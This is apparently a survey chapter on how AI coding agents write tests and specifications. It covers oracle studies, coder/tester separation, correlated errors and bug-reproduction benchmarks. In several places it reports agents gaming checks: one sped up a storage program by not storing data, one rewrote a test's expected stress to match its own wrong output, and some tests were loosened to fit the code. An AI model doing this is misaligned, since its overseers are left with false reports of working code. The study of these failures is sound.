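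In later, harder tests, Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 models for full preconditions and postconditions for 40 tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right in 78 percent of attempts on average. Newer models would probably do better, but some errors came from small details in the wording. In a task about runs of the same letter, two of the best models also counted repeated digits. In another, the models had to decide whether a "space" includes a vertical tab, and the researchers concede that the description was ambiguous.

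*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents write formal specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. The researchers made the specifications executable and ran them on the official tests and on inputs contestants had designed to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, and the other leading models on 51 to 58 percent. Agents often failed to specify problems they could solve in code. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. A language model judging the specifications missed 26 percent of the failures that running them revealed.

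### Two studies of test oracles for real bugs

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, July 2026) comes closest to the situation of an agent that has only a request. Ma and Eisty took ten bugs from Lang, a Defects4J project that handles text and numbers. For each bug, they compared the faulty and repaired code, described the intended behaviour as a business requirement, and wrote a reference oracle from it. Five models then wrote their own oracles in Java from the requirement and the method's signature, without seeing any source code or examples.

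The researchers ran the oracles on new test cases and measured how often they agreed with the reference oracle and with the actual program.

| Model | Agreement with reference oracle | Agreement with program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models agreed slightly more with the reference oracle, as expected of models that had seen only the requirement. Results varied greatly between bugs. All the models handled a time-zone lookup perfectly but did badly on a rule for choosing a number type from the count of decimal digits.

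These figures are probably optimistic for ordinary requests. The researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the repair, so they knew which details mattered. A shop owner writing a discount rule doesn't know which part an agent will overlook. The study also measured agreement on test cases but didn't report how many of the ten bugs the oracles would have caught. Ma and Eisty found no clear link between a requirement's ambiguity and the models' accuracy, but they could easily have missed a link because they studied only ten bugs and took their ambiguity ratings from a single language model.

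*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, January 2026) covers 36 recent bugs from Java projects on GitHub. For each bug, the researchers took a test that exposed it, removed the assertions and asked StarCoder or GPT-4o-mini to write new ones. The prompts contained the remaining test code and, in some conditions, the faulty method or its whole class, but no requirement or bug report. An answer counted as accurate if the completed test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one.

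| What the model saw | Compiled | Accurate | Accurate among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test code only | 49.4% | 40.7% | 83% |
| Test code and faulty method | 59.2% | 40.4% | 68% |
| Test code and whole class | 76.3% | 53.6% | 70% |

Seeing the class helped overall because many more tests compiled. But among tests that compiled, those written without the code were accurate more often, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. Those tests may have involved easier bugs, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that models need names and types from the code more than they need the method's body.

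Prompts that asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step did worse than simple ones, mostly because fewer of the resulting tests compiled. The best combination, GPT-4o-mini with the whole class and three example assertions, reached 74 percent.

Both models are old, and the task was easier than an agent's usual one because every test already contained an input that triggered the bug. The model only had to supply the correct expected result. The study also included no correct code, so it can't show how often such assertions would wrongly fail on a working program.

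### Proofs as oracles

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that benchmarks should ask models for machine-checked proofs as well as code that passes tests. Part of their argument is statistical. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes k randomly chosen tests is

P = (1 − ε)^k

If one order in a thousand exceeds 300 dollars, a hundred random orders will fail to reveal the missing cap about 90 percent of the time. A test writer who reads the rule will deliberately include a large order, so the formula is a weaker argument against tests based on the request. But even well-chosen tests leave most inputs unchecked, while a proof covers all of them.

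The researchers also measured how often models could prove whether their programs were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and 142 of them passed their tests. Given up to 50 attempts to prove each of those programs correct and 50 to prove it wrong, the model proved 29 correct and none wrong, leaving 113 unsettled. GPT-5.1 proved 35 correct and left 101 unsettled. The researchers accept that most of the unsettled programs are probably correct, so these figures reflect the models' limited ability to write proofs more than weak tests. Newer models may be able to settle more of the programs.

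In six case studies, researchers applied the idea to real bugs in SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy that the projects' own tests had missed. For each bug, they wrote a short specification that the repaired code satisfied and the faulty code violated. They picked the six from about twenty attempts, partly because some of the others relied on assumptions that didn't hold elsewhere in the project.

The main reply is that a proof establishes only what its specification states. Suppose an agent overlooks the cap and writes this specification:

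∀t ≥ 100: discount(t) = t/10

A verifier would accept the faulty function for every order of 100 dollars or more and would reject the function once somebody added the cap. The specification would enforce the same fault as `discount(400) == 40`, but for every order above 300 dollars.

Krentsel and colleagues asked an agent to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data, and the agent increased its speed sixfold by not storing the data. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program recreated them on request. Nobody had thought to write down that a storage program must store what its users give it. The researchers add that a proof depends on assumptions about the world in which the program runs. For instance, a proof about exact numbers doesn't show that a program using rounded decimals charges the right number of cents.

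Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that specifications can miss the intent and want experts to review them. They argue that specifications are easier to review than tests because a specification is a single explicit statement. That seems right for the discount rule, where one formula replaces five examples, but experts also make mistakes. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers rated it strong, although a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

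### Testing the specification

Hand-calculated examples can test a specification before anyone writes the program. A correct specification of the discount must accept 30 dollars for a 400-dollar order and reject 40. The specification without the cap fails both checks. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used examples in a similar way. Models wrote preconditions and postconditions for 110 programs, and the examples exposed some postconditions that were too weak but that the verifier had accepted. In the end, 96.4 percent of the final versions were logically equivalent to an expert's.

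This works only if somebody thinks of an order that exposes the error. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests another approach, in which one model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. For the discount, the translation might be "orders of 100 dollars or more get a tenth off", and the comparison would show that the cap is missing. If the first model had seen the request, it might have included the cap in its translation even though the specification omits it.

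The method's score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of defective ones it rejected. Across four formal languages, it scored 88 to 93 percent, compared with 80 to 84 percent when one model received both the request and the specification. Part of the gain came from telling the second model which differences in form don't affect meaning. In a variant where the second model also received the specification, the separate translation helped weaker models most and barely helped the strongest one.

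## Giving code and tests to different agents

An agent that overlooks the cap while writing `discount` may overlook it again when it works out the expected values for the tests. If a second agent, the tester, writes the tests, it reads the rule afresh and may notice the cap. How likely it is to notice depends partly on what it shares with the coder, the agent that writes the function.

### Four kinds of independence

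| What the two agents may share | How sharing it can hide the missing cap |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The tester reads the coder's remark that large orders simply get 10 percent off |
| Source code | The tester traces the function and expects 40 |
| Underlying model | Both agents tend to skip the same part of a sentence |
| Source of requirements | Both agents work from a ticket whose author left out the cap |

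A project can separate the agents in one of these ways but not the others. Konstantinou and colleagues found that giving the tester a new conversation helps little if it can still read the function.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that restricts file access by keeping hidden tests in a separate container and making visible tests read-only. However, Claude Code fills every role, so all the roles share blind spots. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a benchmark for which agents wrote the tests and reference solutions in separate sessions, with separate file permissions. By default, the agents writing tests and the agents writing solutions also used models from different families, but both worked from the same approved description of each task.

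The source of requirements is the easiest of the four to overlook. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan et al., 2026) points out that a description generated from buggy code still depends on that code, even if the test writer sees only the description.

Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, report a case from their company, which builds software for small service firms. One agent writes the code and another writes the tests, both from a detailed specification that they call a contract. The server code for a payment feature passed its tests after two rounds, but the company later found that the code applied discounts incorrectly to the final charge and ignored deposits customers had paid outside the payment service. The contract had left out the rules for both discounts and deposits, so the testing agent had no reason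 to check them.

A project could reduce this risk by giving the coder the ticket and the tester the shop's original message. If whoever wrote the ticket left out the cap, the test for a 400-dollar order would fail.

### A workflow that hides the function body

For the discount function, the work could proceed as follows:

1. Both agents receive the request and the function's interface, which consists of its name, its parameters and the kind of result it returns.
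2. The coder writes the function. The tester works out expected values from the request and writes the tests. Neither agent can open the other's files.
3. A script runs the tests on the function.
4. If a test fails, the coder receives limited feedback and rereads the request before changing the code.
5. If the coder still thinks the function is right, somebody else settles the disagreement.

The tester's copy of the project can contain a placeholder in place of the real function:

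```python
def discount(total):
    """Return the discount in dollars for an order total in dollars."""
    raise NotImplementedError("implementation hidden")
```

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) uses placeholders like this one. The agents could read the remaining files and run commands, but running the hidden code produced an error. The network connected only to the model provider, so the agents could not look up the original project online. The researchers discarded any changes to the production code and ran the finished tests on the complete program.

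In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) instead gave their tester a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read as source. A tester with this access can investigate suspicious behaviour, but it can also copy the program's output into an assertion. Compiled Python files are fairly easy to turn back into readable code. To prevent copying, the tester could commit its expected values before it receives the compiled program.

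How much the coder should learn about a failing test is a compromise:

| Feedback | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | "1 of 5 tests failed" | The coder has to guess what is wrong |
| Test name | `test_cap_on_large_orders` | A name like `test_cap_400` reveals the input |
| Written explanation | "Large orders get more than the request allows" | It can spread the tester's own misreading |
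| The whole test | `assert discount(400) == 30` | The coder can special-case 400 |

Ma and colleagues argue that a coder can learn from test names which behaviour to fix without learning how the tests check it, but this holds only if the names contain no inputs or expected values. For the discount function, an explanation that quotes "capped at 30 dollars" would be more useful than a test name, and the coder could check it against the request.

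### AgentCoder and a more recent design

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AgentCoder*, built an early version of this workflow. A programmer agent wrote the function. A test designer agent, which did not see the code, wrote tests of ordinary cases, edge cases and large inputs. A script ran the tests and returned any error messages to the programmer, for up to five rounds. The researchers compared this with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in one conversation, on two collections of short Python tasks:

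| Measure | One agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests, HumanEval | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Correct tests, MBPP | 51.8% | 89.9% |
| Tasks solved, HumanEval | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Tasks solved, MBPP | 79.4% | 89.9% |

The improvement did not require a second model, because the separate agents all used GPT-3.5-turbo. Huang and colleagues also credit their prompts for the tester, so using separate agents may not explain the whole improvement.

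*AgentCoder* has no step for questioning a test, so the programmer agent has to revise the code whenever a test fails. Even with GPT-4, about one test in ten was wrong. If these errors were independent, 41 percent of five-test suites would contain at least one wrong test, and the programmer agent would have to break correct code to pass it.

*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes iCAT-agent, a system for fixing reported problems in existing projects. A patch editor changes the code while a validator writes tests. The editor receives test results but not the test code, and the validator does not see the editor's reasoning.

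The researchers wanted to prevent errors like one a single agent made while working on Django. The agent wrongly removed an optimisation from a database query, then wrote a test that checked for the query's new form instead of its results.

With GPT-5.4, iCAT-agent solved 67.4 percent of the 731 issues in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 59.1 percent for a simple single-agent program using the same model. The two systems also differ in how they search projects and pass on information, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separate testing. If an issue report lacks detail, an explorer agent first searches the project and sends its findings to both the editor and the validator. Sharing the findings saves work, but a mistake by the explorer can mislead both agents.

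### How often two misreadings coincide

Suppose the coder misreads the cap with probability p_c and the tester with probability p_t. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the probability that both misread it is

P(both) = p_c p_t + ρ √(p_c(1 − p_c) p_t(1 − p_t))

The first term is the probability that both agents make the error if their errors are independent. The second adds the overlap that comes from shared habits or difficulties. If each agent misreads the cap 10 percent of the time, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

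| Correlation | Both misread | Only the coder | Only the tester | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If the coder's and tester's errors are independent, the tester reads the rule correctly in 90 percent of the cases where the coder misread it, but this falls to 45 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

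When both agents misread the cap, a test misses the fault only if both misreadings give the same result for the tested input. Suppose the coder omits the cap, while the tester thinks that orders above 300 dollars get no discount. The test expects 0 for a 400-dollar order, the function returns 40, and the failure gives someone a reason to reread the rule. If the tester instead thinks that the cap applies only from 500 dollars, a test at 400 dollars passes but one at 600 dollars fails.

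The calculation also assumes that the tester checks an order above 300 dollars.

### Programs by independent authors

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and real errors may overlap more or less. Researchers first studied such overlaps in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Some engineers also proposed using a second version as a pseudo-oracle, to check the first version's output. Both ideas work best when the different authors' mistakes are independent.

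In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted program.

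Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The reported statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes.

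One shared fault was forgetting that when three points lie on a straight line, two of them can be in opposite directions from the third, not just in the same direction. Four students also wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer works with limited precision. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but the failures coincided on only eight inputs, so programs built on the same misconception can fail mostly on different inputs.

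Knight and Leveson thought the versions failed together because some parts of the problem were harder for everybody, not because of the specification, which other researchers had already used and corrected. When supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it had examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. The original paper concludes that using several versions may help less than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that it is useless.

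*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent program, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometric mistake. Instead of the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

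Faulty programs often failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different agents wrote them. This happened in 87 of 158 pairs from different agents, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

A coder and a tester cannot form a majority, so they need another way to settle a disagreement.

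### Does a different model help?

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F_i and F_j of T tests independently, they should both fail the same F_i F_j / T tests on average. For example, two programs that each fail 2 of 10 tests should share 0.4 failures. On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and 72 percent did on edge cases like the discount cap.

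Changing the model helped more than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A majority vote among five programs gained 44 percent of the reliability that independent failures would have provided when the programs came from different models, and 24 percent when they came from the same model. So telling a second copy of the coder to "be a sceptical tester" is probably a poor substitute for having another model write the tests.

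Outside programming, models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, even though the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. The errors of two strong models may therefore be less independent than one would expect from different models.

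*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures should not be used in the discount formula, because they compare the sizes of forecasting errors and the formula needs the correlation between two yes-or-no events.

The multiple-choice results need similar caution. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts only cases where two models give the same wrong answer, which is also how a fault escapes when one model writes the code and another writes the tests. Its discussion notes that such agreement depends on the possible answers and on how tempting the wrong ones are. Two models with only three wrong options will often agree by chance. A discount can be any number, so chance agreement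 is less likely, but both models may still choose 40 for a 400-dollar order because it is a very tempting wrong answer.

A tester also does a different job from a second programmer. It can work out the smallest circle around three particular points by hand, without writing a general method, so it might avoid some of the errors that two programmers share. These studies don't show whether it does, because they compared answers with answers or programs with programs, not tests with programs.

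### Coder and tester in a finite-element study

A November 2026 study by Hamdi and colleagues evaluated a coding agent and a testing agent on hard scientific programming. Its 17 tasks concern finite-element analysis, which calculates how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 alternated between the two roles.

Both agents received the specification but worked in separate conversations. The coder could run its own code at most three times before handing over each version. The tester wrote tests from the specification, ran them on the compiled program and returned written feedback with the names of the failing tests. It reran its tests on each new version but could rewrite or remove them. Only the tester could submit the program, and only when all its tests passed.

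Each pair tried every task five times. From these attempts, the researchers estimated how often three out of three attempts would succeed. For a task with c successes in five attempts, the estimate is

C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three attempts from n. Five successes give 100 percent, four give 40 percent, three give 10 percent, and fewer give zero. The overall score is the average for the 17 tasks.

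| Arrangement | Correct programs | All three of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one response | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, one response | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% |

Separating the roles may not have caused these gains. The models working alone had to answer once, without running code, while the pairs could run code, revise it up to 50 times and use up to two million tokens per attempt. The researchers never ran Astra or Fable alone under the same conditions as the pairs.

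Letting a model run and revise its own code can improve its results even without a separate tester, though the gain varies by model. Among six other models that worked alone, Claude Opus 5's three-attempt score rose from 65.9 to 77.1 percent when a simple agent program let it do this, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from 14.1 to 53.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna's score hardly changed. Hamdi and colleagues call their coder and tester experiment exploratory and recommend comparing it with single agents that use the same amount of computation.

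One run shows how a tester can help. Fable's first program for a task on stretchy materials matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable used this feedback to correct one calculation, but four tests still failed. Astra then found that moving the whole boundary of an object sideways put an interior point in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the researchers' evaluation.

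The testers also approved 16 wrong programs in 170 runs. Fifteen of these came from two related tasks about a triangular element for modelling thin plates. On those two tasks, Astra succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts alone and 4 of 10 with a tester, while Fable succeeded in 2 alone and 1 with a tester. On the other 15 tasks, adding a tester raised Astra's successes from 67 to 75 out of 75 attempts, and Fable's from 72 to 74. Adding a tester therefore eliminated nearly all the occasional mistakes but did not clearly help on the tasks where the coder usually failed.

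The results also do not show which model should write the code and which should write the tests. In a separate exercise, 82.6 percent of Astra's tests accepted the reference program and rejected known faulty ones, compared with 49.9 percent of Fable's. Although Fable was also the better coder in a single response, having Fable code and Astra test produced four fewer correct programs out of 85 than the reverse. That difference is too small to rank the pairs.

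### How agents' checks of their own code failed

The researchers tried separate roles because of weaknesses they had seen when agents checked their own work. They analysed 249 wrong programs that the six other models had submitted after working alone. Three language models labelled the weaknesses in the agent's checks for each program, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which their labels differed. A program could have several labels.

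| Weakness | Share of the 249 cases | Equivalent for `discount` |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 73.1% | Testing only orders up to 300 dollars |
| Checks too general | 70.3% | Checking only that larger orders never get smaller discounts |
| Same error in code and expected result | 28.5% | Omitting the cap from both |
| Test accommodated to the code | 12.0% | Changing 30 to 40 in the test |
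| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | Rewriting the function just before submitting it |
| Assertion too loose | 4.4% | Accepting any discount within 10 dollars of 30 |

In one task, Kimi K3 made the same mistake about a material property in its program and in its tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the researchers' five checks. In another task, Kimi K3 had the correct expected stress but replaced it with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output.

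A separate tester is most likely to help with these two weaknesses, because it doesn't share the coder's conversation or need to defend the coder's result. Letting only the tester submit also helps prevent untested last-minute changes. But the two most common weaknesses, trying too few situations and relying on checks that are too general, do not come from a lack of independence. A separate tester can have them too, so it needs good instructions about what to test.

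The 28.5 percent applies only to programs that were wrong. Estimating the overall chance that an agent's code and tests share an error would also require data on the runs that succeeded.

### Who decides when they disagree

Suppose the tester expects 30 for a 400-dollar order and the function returns 40. Under the calculation's assumptions, the coder and the tester are equally likely to have misread the rule. Always trusting the test would then break a correct program in half of the cases where only one of them is wrong, while always trusting the code would make the tester pointless.

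In Hamdi and colleagues' study, the tester made the final decision but could revise its tests. iCAT-agent's validator can revise its tests only if they are incomplete or if repeated failures suggest that one is wrong. Chen and colleagues tell it to strengthen its checks and not to loosen them to let a failing patch pass. This instruction protects good tests, but making a test stricter doesn't correct a wrong expected value.

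At Sengupta and colleagues' company, an arbiter sorts each failure into one of four classes before anyone changes the code:

| Class | Discount example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The function omits the cap | The coder fixes the function |
| Gap in the contract | The contract omits the cap | Somebody adds it, and the agents try again |
| Noise | The test environment crashed | Somebody repairs the test set-up |
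| Ambiguity | The cap could apply per order or per item | Somebody clarifies the contract, and the coder starts again |

This avoids sending the coder back to a problem that more coding cannot solve. But no class clearly covers a tester that misread an unambiguous rule, a common problem in *AgentCoder*. An arbiter needs a fifth class for wrong tests, or it may send correct code back to the coder as buggy.

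An arbiter for the discount function could receive the request, the 400-dollar order and the two proposed answers, 30 and 40, without learning which came from the code. It would have to choose one and quote the words in the request that justify its choice. The words "capped at 30 dollars" show that 30 is correct, and the agent that was wrong can then correct its work. Hiding the source of each answer keeps the arbiter from favouring the code or the test, although a third model may still misread the request the same way one of the others did.

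If the arbiter finds no wording that settles which of the two answers is right, another vote would only add a third guess, so the question should go to the shop.

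## Tests that fail before a fix and pass after it

An agent that repairs existing code, unlike one that writes a new function, starts with a program that someone knows is faulty. It can check that a test fails on that program, although it can't run the test on the correct program, which doesn't exist yet. A test that fails before a fix and passes after it is a fail-to-pass test. Researchers call it a reproduction test when its author writes it from a bug report, because its failure before the fix reproduces the reported problem.

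### From a bug report to a repair

Suppose the shop has used the faulty `discount` for some months, and its bookkeeper reports, "A 400-dollar order got 40 dollars off. The discount should never exceed 30." The agent can then work in this order:

1. Turn the report into a test, `assert discount(400) == 30`.
2. Run the test on the unchanged code.
3. Confirm that it fails for the reported reason.
4. Add the missing cap.
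5. Rerun the same test, which should now pass.
6. Run the project's older tests to see whether the fix broke anything.

When the test runs on the unchanged code, the function returns 40 instead of the expected 30. Both numbers appear in the bug report, so the test has reproduced the fault that the bookkeeper saw. If the test passes, somebody may have already fixed the bug, or the test may be running a different copy of the code.

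An agent that runs its tests only on the repaired function can't tell a good test from a weak one, because `discount(400) == 30` and `discount(200) == 20` both pass there. Requiring a failure on the old code rules out the weak test and the fault-enforcing test that expects 40. An invalid test also fails on the old code, but it still fails after a correct fix. Running the tests on the old code also catches expected values copied from the faulty function's output, because a test with such a value passes there.

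### Failures that reproduce nothing

A test can fail on the old code for reasons that have nothing to do with the bug:

```python
from pricing import discount  # the project has no pricing module

def test_large_order():
    assert discount(400) > 0
```

Python stops at the import, before it calls the function, so the test would fail in the same way if `discount` were correct. Suppose the agent creates `pricing.py` and moves the faulty function into it. The test then goes from failing to passing, although the cap is still missing. A script that checks only whether the test run succeeded would accept the test.

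A test's failure before the fix is often unrelated to the bug, even when a recent model wrote the test. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 340 real issues from projects in eight programming languages and asked for tests that reproduced them. They then ran the tests on the original code and on the developers' fixed version.

| Agent and model | At least one test failed on the original code | At least one of those passed after the fix | No test failed after the fix either |
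|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% |

In one of the issues, from the search tool ripgrep, the agent's test expected line numbers in the output but didn't turn on the option that prints them, so it failed both before and after the fix. An issue in the date library Day.js gave an exact date and the expected text. Copying both into a test did not reproduce the bug, because the result also depended on the current time and on plugins the test had to enable.

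An agent can also spoil a good test by editing it later. For an issue in the web framework Express, one agent wrote a test that reproduced the failure, then revised it to satisfy the project's style rules. The revised test no longer exercised the reported behaviour. An agent should therefore rerun the test on the original code after every edit to the test, which is easy if it keeps a clean copy of that code.

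In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) read 435 failed reproduction tests and sorted them by cause. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, wrote the tests using two different tools.

| Cause | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the test environment | 120 | 27.6% |
| Wrong use of a library | 101 | 23.2% |
| Steps that don't trigger the bug | 65 | 14.9% |
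| Wrong assertion | 58 | 13.3% |
| Wrong input or mock | 35 | 8.0% |
| Output in a different format than expected | 26 | 6.0% |
| Misunderstood requirement | 19 | 4.4% |
| No test, or a wrong file path | 11 | 2.5% |

Most of these tests failed for mundane reasons, and few failed because the model had misunderstood the issue. But a test that crashes during set-up can't reveal a misunderstanding, and the share of all tests in which the model had misunderstood the issue was slightly higher with the stronger model. The researchers also added a hint to 11 of the issue descriptions, such as a reminder to make the assertions cover every valid file format. Seven of the new tests worked, including all three that replaced tests with a wrong assertion. The researchers wrote each hint after finding out what had gone wrong, which an agent working on a new issue can't do.

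The ReProAgent system (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a review after a test fails. A language model checks whether the test triggers and asserts what the report describes, whether the failure follows from the test's logic or from something incidental such as a missing package, and whether the error matches the symptom in the report. The import error above would fail the second check.

The researchers' example is a Django issue in which a message stored with an empty string for its tags comes back with `None` instead. ReProAgent's test stores such a message, reloads it and asserts that the tags are still an empty string. The test should therefore fail because the tags are `None`. A failure caused by a Django configuration error would not count.

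When the researchers removed both this review and the repeated attempts based on test results, the success rate with the model Qwen3-Coder fell from 60 to 23 percent. It is unclear how much of that drop came from removing the review.

### What an agent can check without the correct fix

Researchers judge a reproduction test with the help of the fix that the project's developers eventually wrote. If R is the original code and R ∘ X* is the code after the developers' fix X*, a test t succeeds when

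exec(t, R) = fail and exec(t, R ∘ X*) = pass

In the terms of the four classes, t is then fault-revealing, with the developers' version as the reference.

An agent working on an open issue doesn't have X*. It can run the test on R and on R ∘ X, where X is its own patch, but the same misunderstanding may have shaped both the patch and the test. Suppose the bookkeeper had written, "A 400-dollar order got 40 dollars off. The discount should stop at 300 dollars." The bookkeeper means that the discount should stop growing there, but the agent thinks larger orders should get no discount. It writes `assert discount(400) == 0`, sees the test fail because the function returns 40, changes the function to return 0, and sees the test pass. The test fails before the patch and passes after it, but the correct discount is 30 dollars, so the patch has increased the error from 10 dollars to 30.

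The sequence therefore shows that the patched code produces the number the test checks for and that the old code does not. Confirming that this number is right requires comparing it with the report or with the shop's original rule.

### From LIBRO to DPIAgent

Before language models, tools for reproducing bugs dealt mostly with crashes, which a test can detect without an expected value. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022), by Kang, Yoon and Yoo, presented LIBRO, an early system for bug reports of all kinds. LIBRO showed a model examples of reports and matching tests, then filtered and ranked the tests the model proposed. It reproduced 251 of 750 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults, and its first suggestion was correct for 149 of them. It did about as well on 31 reports that were too recent for the model to have seen in training.

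LIBRO had no access to the fix, so it had to estimate which of its tests reproduced the bug. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reports that LIBRO could reach a precision of up to 90 percent by suggesting tests only when it was more likely to have succeeded. Precision matters because developers would soon stop reading suggestions that were mostly wrong.

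In 2024 Mündler and colleagues published SWT-Bench, which turned the repair tasks of SWE-bench into testing tasks. The system receives an issue and the code before the fix, and has to write tests that fail on that code and pass once the developers' fix is applied. The Verified subset has 433 issues from Python projects. The figures below come from *DPIAgent* (2026), except those for ReProAgent, which come from Zhang and colleagues.

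| System | Model | SWT-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| LIBRO | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.1% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | 62.4% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | 70.3% |
| DPIAgent | GPT-5-mini | 74.3% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 79.8% |
| DPIAgent | GPT-5 | 81.8% |
| DPIAgent, best of six tests | GPT-5 | 86.2% |

Better models account for much of the progress. OpenHands, a general coding agent, scored 27.7 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 79.8 percent with GPT-5.

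DPIAgent divides the work into two phases. In the first, the agent explores the code and writes a summary that gives the bug's location and cause, the expected and actual behaviour, a way to trigger the bug, existing tests to imitate, and a plan for the new test. The agent receives the tools for editing test files only after it has written this summary. DPIAgent scored higher than SWE-agent, the program it builds on, by 14 points with GPT-5-mini, 9 with GPT-5 and 2 with Claude Opus 4.5. The imposed order seems to help stronger models less.

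Scores on Python issues don't carry over to other languages. In the study by Kusama and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5 percent of the Python issues but only 52.5 percent of those in C++. The C++ projects were the largest, so the language itself may not be the main reason for the gap. SWT-Bench's issues are also public and several years old, so a model may have seen some of the fixes in training.

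### Choosing a test by running it against several fixes

The last row of the table uses a method from e-Otter++ that partly makes up for the missing fix. DPIAgent rewrites the issue in five different styles and produces one test from each version and one from the original. A separate coding agent writes three candidate fixes. DPIAgent then runs all six tests on the original code and on each repaired version, and drops any test that doesn't go from failing to passing with at least one candidate. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the candidates, a test t gets the score

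S(t) = the number of candidates bᵢ for which t fails before bᵢ and passes after it

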